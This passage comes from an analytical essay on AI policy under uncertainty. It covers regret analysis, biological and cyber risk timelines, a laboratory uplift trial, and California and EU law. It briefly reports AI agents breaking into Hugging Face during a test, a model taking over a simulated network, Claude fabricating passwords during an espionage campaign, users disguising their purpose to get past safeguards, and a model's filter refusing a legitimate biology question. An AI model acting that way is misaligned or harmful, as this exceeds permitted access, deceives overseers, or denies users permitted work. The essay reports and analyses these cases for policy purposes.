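| No action | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| Reporting rules | 10 | 300 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Strict limits | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

Doing nothing is the best policy if AI is harmless, at a cost of 0, and strict limits are best if it is dangerous, at a cost of 250. A policy's regret in each case is its cost minus the cost of the best policy. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would choose reporting rules, for which that regret is 50.

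Suppose the reports reveal the danger too late for limits to help, and the harm raises the cost of reporting rules to 900. Their regret in the dangerous case rises from 50 to 650, so strict limits become the better choice, because their largest regret is 250. This happens whenever reporting rules cost more than 500 in the dangerous case. Supporters of the two policies can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether the warning would come in time.

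The method still relies partly on judgments of probability, because someone has to choose which futures go into the table. If an official adds one in which unrestricted AI cures many diseases and strict limits cost 2,000, the largest regret of strict limits becomes 2,000, and the method favors reporting rules even with the late warning. The official will leave out a future in which aliens land, presumably because it is too unlikely to plan for.

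How precisely one needs to know the probability of danger depends on when the warning comes. With a timely warning, reporting rules have the lowest expected cost at any probability between about 1.4% and 83%, so people who disagree widely about the danger could all support them. With a late warning, the range shrinks to between about 9% and 27%. Below that range, doing nothing has the lowest expected cost, and above it, strict limits do. Someone who put the danger at 15% would therefore still choose reporting rules with a late warning, although strict limits do best in the regret table, because regret gives an unlikely case as much weight as a likely one.

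### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making around the search for such broad ranges. Water agencies in the American West have used it to plan for droughts whose probability they cannot get from climate models. The method starts with a policy and looks for the futures in which that policy fails, whereas an ordinary analysis starts by agreeing on the most likely future and then finds the best policy for it.

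Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on the options and on what would count as failure. They then use a computer model to run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without deciding which are likely. Next they look for what the failures have in common. A water agency might learn that its plan fails only if rainfall drops by a tenth and a new reservoir is late. The agency can then change the plan to cover that combination and test it again, or decide that the combination is too improbable to be worth the money. It considers probability only at this last stage, and only for that combination.

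In the example with the three policies, reporting rules fail when the warning is late, so an analyst would try to repair them before rejecting them. Suppose the government adds spending on defences, such as more secure hospitals and the screening of DNA orders, which brings the combined policy's cost to 60 if AI is harmless. If the defences limit the damage enough to keep the total cost in the dangerous case to 300 even after a late warning, the largest regret is 60, far less than under strict limits. This numerical argument for resilience depends entirely on the figure of 300.

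No one seems to have carried out a full analysis of this kind for AI policy. It would need a model of how each measure changes the outcome, and there is little evidence on that. But officials can use the basic procedure with pen and paper, asking under what conditions each proposal would fail and whether a cheap addition would help. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a related case for "optionality". It sees a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years and profound uncertainty about how, so it wants governments to be able to respond to a broad range of scenarios. That could include preparing the power to impose limits, which Narayanan and Kapoor would probably like less than an early-warning system.

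### An implied estimate, and harms that allow no recovery

Critics reply that a government cannot avoid judging the probability of catastrophe. If it turns down a measure that costs 250 and would certainly prevent a possible loss of 100,000, it acts as if the chance of that loss were below 0.25%, even if no one writes the figure down. An unstated estimate can be just as wrong and is harder to correct.

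Narayanan and Kapoor come close to an estimate themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic, which implies roughly 0.015%. They could answer that they were commenting on a word and that their policy does not depend on the figure. Their support for DNA screening does not, because screening is worthwhile as a defense against ordinary criminals, but their advice to reject limits on AI development would be bad if the danger were 15% and the limits worked. They are right that a government should not treat 3% as a measurement. It should still ask whether the probability could plausibly be above the threshold that would justify the policy it is considering, and publish its reasons.

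The other main objection is that resilience works best against repeated harms that people can recover from. Companies learned to defend themselves against worms because they survived each attack and could prepare better for the next. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A policy of recovering from shocks would not help after an irreversible loss of control. The precautionary principle is meant for this kind of case.

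Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it control over important ones, and that secure infrastructure protects against misaligned systems as well as criminals. The Hugging Face break-in weakens the first point, because nobody had given those agents control over anything important and they got access by breaking in. Secure infrastructure would have helped there, but estimating how much it would help against a far more capable system is as hard as estimating the catastrophe itself.

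They acknowledge that some of their proposals could backfire. Promoting competition by releasing models with open weights would spread the means of defence, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend that governments pursue such policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. This is sound advice for most of their proposals, since a government can cut a research budget or rewrite a reporting rule, but nobody can recall published weights. They prefer policies that do no harm if their assumptions fail, and by that standard the release of the most capable open models should have to meet a stricter test than their other proposals.

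## Whether the evidence arrives in time: biological and cyber risks

A government can safely start with light measures if it gets a warning early enough to tighten them before serious harm occurs. Two AI risks now have a long enough history to check how far in advance warnings come. One is that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, and the other is that AI helps people break into computers or breaks into them without being asked.

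### Two timelines

Any comparison of dates depends on which events count. This one starts in March 2023, when OpenAI discussed biological and cyber risks in the system card for GPT-4. Other people had warned about both earlier, but using a single document gives both risks the same starting date. A government response counts if it placed a legal duty on someone. A test counts as credible if people or models attempted practical tasks and someone other than the developer ran it. A harm counts if it had identifiable victims and AI did much of the work.

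In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) disclosed what was probably the first well-documented cyber harm of this kind. A criminal had used the company's Claude Code tool to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. There were at least 17 targets, including healthcare providers and emergency services. No AI-enabled biological attack had happened by February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and none was publicly known by that November.

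| Event | Biological misuse | Months after March 2023 | Cyber misuse | Months after March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | 0 | The same document | 0 |
| First binding government response | US executive order, October 2023 | 7 | The same order | 7 |
| First credible test | Randomised laboratory trial, February 2026 | 35 | UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, May 2024 | 14 |
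| First documented harm | None known by November 2026 | Over 44 | Data theft and extortion, August 2025 | 29 |

A credible test of the biological risk took 21 months longer to arrive than one of the cyber risk. The cyber test came 15 months before the first documented cyber harm. These numbers depend on choices such as what counts as a credible test. If a written exam counts, the date of the biological test becomes April 2025 and the difference shrinks to 11 months.

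Governments acted on both risks before there was a credible test of either. President Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests and set up screening of synthetic DNA purchases. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, seven months before Anthropic disclosed the extortion. An early rule helps only if it is still in force when the danger arrives, and a rule with little evidence behind it is easy to revoke.

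### The biological safeguards of 2025

In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, and several other institutions published a test of how well people and AI models solve practical problems in virology. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

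This removed an argument that developers had relied on. Until recently, METR (2026) explains, they could point to biology tests on which models did worse than experts and conclude that the risk was low. A model that cannot answer the questions probably cannot coach a beginner. Once models did better than the experts, the tests could no longer rule out the danger. High scores don't prove the danger either, because laboratory work also takes practice and steady hands, and a model that answers well may still be a poor coach.

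Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. In its own trial, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet. Even so, Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed the protections. It said it added them anyway because it had expected since its previous model that a future model might need them, it wanted to practise using them before they became essential, and it could remove them later if further tests were reassuring.

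The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read questions and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous biological, chemical and nuclear material. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. The company also introduced over 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, to stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

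OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards it had designed for a system that could. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Google also strengthened its precautions that year.

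These decisions resemble the mild version of the precautionary principle. The companies acted without proof, chose a measure much less drastic than withholding the model, and could reverse it. They also made work harder for other people. In September 2026 the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to research a laboratory technique that helps doctors find infections in patients' samples. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a post on a researcher's blog, reports that every other model the blogger tried answered the question. A molecular biologist gave the best answers from two models with public weights 85%, and one of those answers had cost five cents. This is weak evidence about how good the models are, because he graded only one question and had written it himself. But the episode does suggest that a filter can inconvenience a legitimate scientist while someone with bad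 intentions switches to another model.

### The randomised trial

Nine months after Anthropic added its safeguards, the results of the first large laboratory trial came out. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

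The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers often use to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave the participants instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

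Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The main result therefore rests on nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The statistical range is wide, from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that it helped at all was about 86%. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the researchers chose this combined analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less persuasive than a planned analysis.

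The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. It also makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, but it does not establish that AI had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were lower, and at those rates a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

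The conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Participants received a working laboratory and all their materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they used models without the usual filters. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, they had only four hours' training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

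### What better models might change

AI helps novices far more with biology tasks done at a computer than with hands-on work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were partly limiting the models' performance.

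A popular explanation for this gap is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing a job. If that is the barrier, better models may not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues looked for another explanation in the participants' chats and notebooks (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). They focused on the DNA task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set, a computational problem that requires no manual skill.

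In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group got this choice right and 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21%. That suggested the practical work was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

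This weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, though it doesn't show that a repeat would find a large effect. The 29 may have been the most capable participants, and as of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models with a new group of beginners.

Even a real improvement might matter little if an attacker has many other steps to get right. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker with a 50% chance of succeeding at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of succeeding overall. If AI made two of those steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.6%. If it helped that much with all seven, the chance would rise to 9%. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many steps AI helps with, and the trial covered only some of them.

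Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports that biologists with PhDs wrote better plans for a catastrophic biological scenario with the model than with the internet alone, scoring 0.64 against 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse the company had disrupted since December, including biological misuse. The five biological cases involved researchers rather than beginners, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the researchers had got around the company's controls and disguised their purpose, but that Anthropic was unsure what they wanted. Anthropic banned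 the accounts and has put stronger biological safeguards on its latest models.

### Rising cyber results and real break-ins

The evidence on hacking has been quicker to collect and easier to interpret, because a hacking exercise takes place on a computer, as a real attack does, and testers can repeat it for every new model. In the UK AI Security Institute's first results, published in May 2024, several models solved security puzzles written for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. In December 2025, the institute reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%, and that one model had completed a task meant for experts with up to ten years' experience.

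In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated takeover of a company's network from beginning to end, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the takeover would take a person about 20 hours. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-defended company's network.

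In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude also made things up, for example reporting passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

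Anthropic later examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures cover only the people whom one company caught, and they don't count victims. They also don't establish marginal risk, since some of these people could have written their tools without AI.

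In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no criminal involved. Officials reacted to this and the earlier incidents within weeks or months, mostly with questions. About two weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage, a US House committee asked the company's chief executive to testify. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face break-in. So far the incidents have led mainly to investigations and draft laws rather than new duties, so visible harm does not guarantee a quick change in the rules.

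### What each view would have advised

The table applies the four views to three moments when a government could have acted. The advice in it is inferred from each view's general position, and some people who hold these views would no doubt put it differently.

| View | Biology, May 2025: models outscore virologists | Cyber, November 2025: Anthropic discloses espionage | Cyber, April 2026: a model takes over a simulated network |
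|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limits should wait for strong evidence | Fund a laboratory trial and leave filters to developers | Enforce existing law and find out how much AI added | Repeat the test with active defenders |
| Thin evidence justifies requiring information | Make developers publish what their tests could not rule out | Make developers report such campaigns promptly | Make developers describe how they isolate their tests |
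| Severe harm justifies action before proof | Require filters until better tests exist | Restrict access to the strongest hacking abilities | Forbid risky tests until an outsider has checked the isolation |
| Policy should build resilience | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Secure hospitals and small public agencies | Give defenders early access to the model |

The biological advice and the filters of 2025 should be judged on what people knew at the time, even though the filters can look like an overreaction now that the trial has found little effect and nobody has attacked. There is an unusually good record of what people expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of people would finish the core tasks without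 AI and 27% with it. Virologists expected 30% and 40%. Someone who expected AI to more than double the success rate had good reason to want filters.

A year without an attack gives officials almost no evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. The median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, counting both attacks and laboratory accidents that cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If AI raised that risk to 0.7% a year, the chance of a year without such an outbreak would fall only from 99.7% to 99.3%.

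After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a success for people who wanted better evidence before binding limits, and the filters did not prevent it, because the researchers could switch them off for the experiment. In biology, then, the advice to run a trial and use filters in the meantime looks sound. A legal ban on releasing the models would look worse, since it would have withheld a useful product because of a danger that the best available evidence now suggests was modest.

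For cyber risks, the advice to inspect how developers isolate their tests looks best. That judgment benefits from hindsight too, but the case for inspection was already available in April 2026. A government institute had just found that a model could take over a simulated network by itself, which was a good reason to check that the next such model could not reach a real one. Inspection would also have been much less disruptive than delaying a release. Securing hospitals would have been worthwhile for other reasons but would not have protected Hugging Face. New tests with active defenders would have been informative but could easily have taken longer than the three months that remained.

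### Why biology may give no small warnings

Hackers attack constantly, mostly for money. An attempt costs little and a failure rarely leads to arrest, so they try again. Victims usually learn of an attack when someone demands a ransom, and most can recover. As AI improves, a government can therefore expect many small incidents before a very large one, though the large one could come first.

The first visible sign that AI has made biological attacks easier could be a disastrous attack. Such attacks are extremely rare because most people don't want to commit mass murder, and those who do seldom have the training. Someone who fails in a home laboratory leaves no victims and may leave no trace. But if someone succeeded with a contagious disease, it could spread far beyond the place where it began.

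Even an actual release can go unnoticed. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. The strain was harmless, nobody fell ill, and neighbours complained only about the smell. The authorities learned what had happened only after the cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995, which killed 13 people. AI companies can now see some attempts that would once have been invisible, such as the five biological cases of 2026. But those warnings are ambiguous, and nobody receives them when an attacker runs a model on their own computer.

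Waiting is safe only if a usable warning leaves enough time to confirm it and respond before serious harm occurs. The laboratory trial took about eight months from its first session to publication, after more than a year of work by a team of four. If developers then needed six months to build safeguards, an invented but plausible figure, they would need at least 14 months' warning. In cyber, the first documented harm came 15 months after the first credible test, which would have been barely enough time. Nobody knows how long the equivalent interval will be in biology.

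A government that wants biological evidence before it acts therefore has to rely on test results rather than incidents, and someone has to produce those results regularly. The developers released four new frontier models during the trial. METR, one of whose staff helped to run the trial, proposes such trials about twice a year, with cheaper tests of each model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, so money is a small obstacle, but skilled organisers are harder to find. Trials with experts would also be harder to design than this one.

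The forecasters' answers suggest how a government might use the next result. When they were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If an outbreak caused $1 trillion in damage, the extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion to the expected loss that year, which would justify considerable spending on prevention. This figure is rough, because the middle half of the forecasters' original estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. They also thought such a result was unlikely soon, and expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

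Some measures make sense without waiting for that result. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million pledged by OpenAI and Anthropic. Both governments acted although no attack had happened and no trial had found a large effect.

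METR also thinks developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because a good filter takes months to develop and developers learn with practice to block fewer innocent questions. It accepts that a company may release a model before the next trial's results are in, but only if the company can tighten the safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot tighten the safeguards later, so for the most capable open models, the trial has to come before the release.

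## What early and late rules have cost

California has the fullest record of what happens when a government regulates AI early or waits. Its legislature passed a strict AI bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, partly for lack of evidence. Lighter laws followed in 2025 and 2026. The European Union passed its AI law early and has since postponed part of it.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. At the time, probably no released model had exceeded both thresholds, so Wiener was legislating almost entirely for future systems.

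Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training and testing. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

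The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without the model, which was in effect a test of marginal risk.

Supporters of SB 1047 relied mainly on expert warnings. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies who feared harms up to human extinction. Such people know about unreleased systems, but their letter contained no measurements, only their judgement. Opponents also had no measurements of future models. They included Representative Lofgren, who complained of "little scientific evidence", and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

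### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored how people would use a system, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably meaning evidence of how fast AI is improving and where that leads.

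The first two objections are in tension. A reply from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, since leading AI researchers had helped write it. This second argument is weaker, because researchers can base a bill on their fears as well as their findings.

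Casper and colleagues quote the veto message beside Lofgren's letter as an example of asking for too much evidence. This is a little unfair to Newsom. He begins the sentence they quote by conceding that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", and elsewhere in the message he calls for "proactive guardrails". But he did treat catastrophic risks differently from what he called "specific, known risks". He had signed more than a dozen bills on the known risks in the 30 days before the veto, and he asked for a new analysis only for the catastrophic ones.

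### The working group and its report

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other researchers would help the state produce the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Rishi Bommasani was one of two lead writers. He and Li had signed the 2024 statement asking for "a high evidentiary standard" before highly committal policy, so one might have expected them to tell the state to wait.

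In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers should use many kinds of evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies, because the science of testing AI is too immature for them to demand the randomised trials that medicine relies on. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. Loss of control over AI is harder to predict, because there is no theory of it comparable to the physics of nuclear weapons.

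One argument for foresight draws on the early internet. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems more secure. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to count the machines on the network, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted him but did not fix the underlying weaknesses, and by the time businesses depended on the network, it was too late to rebuild its foundations cheaply.

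Bommasani and colleagues don't establish how much this delay cost. They put the damage at "millions of dollars annually", but in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. They also don't estimate what stricter security would have cost in the 1970s, although they acknowledge that the early design made the internet's benefits possible. Their figure for tobacco is firmer. A 1954 study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, but the first American warning label didn't appear until 1966, and under a 1998 settlement the companies had to pay the states an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years.

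The choice of cases also limits the comparison. The three main histories are all about governments that acted too late, and the shorter ones, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, are about rules that worked. Some commenters on the draft proposed adding policy failures. Without a case in which an early rule did damage, the comparison can show that acting late sometimes does harm, but not that it usually does more harm than acting too soon.

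The group also recorded how quickly the evidence had changed since the veto. Anthropic had added stronger biological safeguards, and Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. These were the companies' own assessments, but they were closer to a "trajectory analysis" than anything Newsom had nine months earlier.

### Choosing which models a rule covers

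Bommasani and colleagues give the most practical response to Newsom's complaint about thresholds. They distinguish thresholds based on the developer (such as its revenue), the cost of training, the model's abilities, and the model's effect on society (such as the number of users). They recommend choosing whichever fits the purpose of the rule. A law against misuse should use a threshold based on dangerous abilities, while a law meant to spare start-ups can use one based on revenue.

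The best measure in principle may not be available in time. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but it learns how many users a model has only after release, too late to decide how to protect the model during training. Regulators must also be able to check the figure, or companies may declare themselves exempt.

The group therefore accepts computing power as an easy first filter but advises against using it alone, partly because better algorithms keep reducing how much a given ability requires. It is also wary of ordinary measures of company size, since a small firm can build a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Legislators should make it possible to change both the measure they choose and its threshold.

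### Which duties survived

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The legislature cites the working group in the law's findings (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The table compares SB 1047 with the legal position after the 2026 laws.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | California law by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required before training | Required of developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
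| Safety tests | Keep detailed records for at least five years | Large developers publish summaries with each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt | Within 15 days, mostly only after injury or damage |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Voluntary |

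The surviving duties are mostly process regulation, and the two that would have directly stopped a dangerous model were dropped. SB 53 kept one idea that Transformer had praised in SB 1047, requiring companies to follow the safety plans they write. It also added a duty for developers to give the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house.

SB 53 also keeps the compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, although Newsom had objected to basing regulation on computing power. It combines the threshold with revenue, the kind of measure his own experts distrusted. The legislature admits in the bill's findings that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that this may require another law.

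Outside audits came back in September 2026, in a much weaker form. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer may pay its assessor, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. If someone sues, a court may consider the audit but need not treat it as conclusive. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, traces the bill to the working group's recommendation of third-party evaluation.

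According to the working group, the evidence of biological risk and of loss of control grew between the veto and SB 53, yet SB 53 required less of developers than the vetoed bill. Politics probably explains more of this difference than research does, because Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign and industry opposition had been strong.

The Hugging Face break-in gives a rough idea of what California lost without SB 1047. SB 53 may not have covered the break-in, but SB 1047 defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the risk demonstrably increased, but it would have found it much harder to argue that SB 1047 did not apply. Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in is guesswork, because an auditor would have checked whether OpenAI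 followed its own safety protocol, and that protocol might have overlooked how the company isolated its tests.

The benefits of the veto are just as hard to measure. Opponents had predicted that developers would stop publishing model weights to avoid liability, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the bill had become law.

### Europe's early law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations, and the Act became law in August 2024.

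The Act lets officials correct some mistakes without a new law. Every year the Commission must consider whether the lists of high-risk and forbidden uses need changing. It can add or remove high-risk uses through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months. It can use the same process to change the threshold for the strictest duties on general-purpose models, currently $10^{25}$ operations. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Commission may also consider other criteria, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 business users.

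None of these powers covered the duties' start dates, so the EU had to amend the Act. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The Omnibus postponed the duties for uses such as hiring to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

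The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 mainly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Some countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the Commission wanted to reduce costs for business. It did not claim that the risks had turned out smaller than expected.

The EU's rules were therefore premature more because the EU was not ready to apply them than because evidence of the danger was lacking. Discrimination by hiring software is among the better-documented harms of AI, yet the duties covering it were delayed by 16 months. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, although the evidence of catastrophic risk from them is much thinner. The delay should also worry anyone who shares Newsom's preference for rules based on how people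 use a system, because there are many more uses than frontier developers, and each use needs its own standards.

A legislature can correct an early law by loosening or tightening it, as the Omnibus did when it postponed some duties and added a ban. But the correction came so late that careful companies had already paid to prepare for the August deadline, while those that bet on a delay had saved the money. As a result, fewer companies may prepare in time for the next deadline.

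### Who estimated the cost of compliance

Andrea Renda and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of the AI Act's compliance costs in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021). The European Commission, which was proposing the law, paid for the study. They calculated that a company with none of the required measures in place would spend about 17% more on a high-risk system. A company that also had to build a quality management system from scratch would pay €193,000 to €330,000 up front and about €71,000 a year for maintenance. These sums would be minor for a large bank but could stop a ten-person start-up.

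Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) gave a far higher total of €31 billion over five years. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank whose donors include large technology companies. Renda and two colleagues, Moritz Laurer and Timothy Yeung, replied that Mueller had applied their 17% figure far too widely. They said the figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5–15% of all AI systems, and only to companies that had done nothing beforehand to meet the requirements. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, Mueller's method gives about €3 billion.

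The reply is convincing about the arithmetic, but both estimates came from sources with a stake in the outcome. Both also date from 2021, before legislators had settled the text. Nobody can check them against actual costs until the high-risk duties apply, and the Omnibus has postponed those duties.

Comparable figures for California are hard to find. Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the governor's request, expect disclosure to be cheap because developers already produce most of the information for their own use. They also cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to handle mandatory incident reports. That system covers a large share of the country's infrastructure, so handling reports from a handful of AI developers should cost far less, but the government would still have to pay officials to read them.

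### How often precaution has been a false alarm

Opponents of early rules often argue that precaution tends to backfire. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, examined this claim in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), where Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts on regulation. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if a government had acted against a risk that later evidence showed to be absent or minor.

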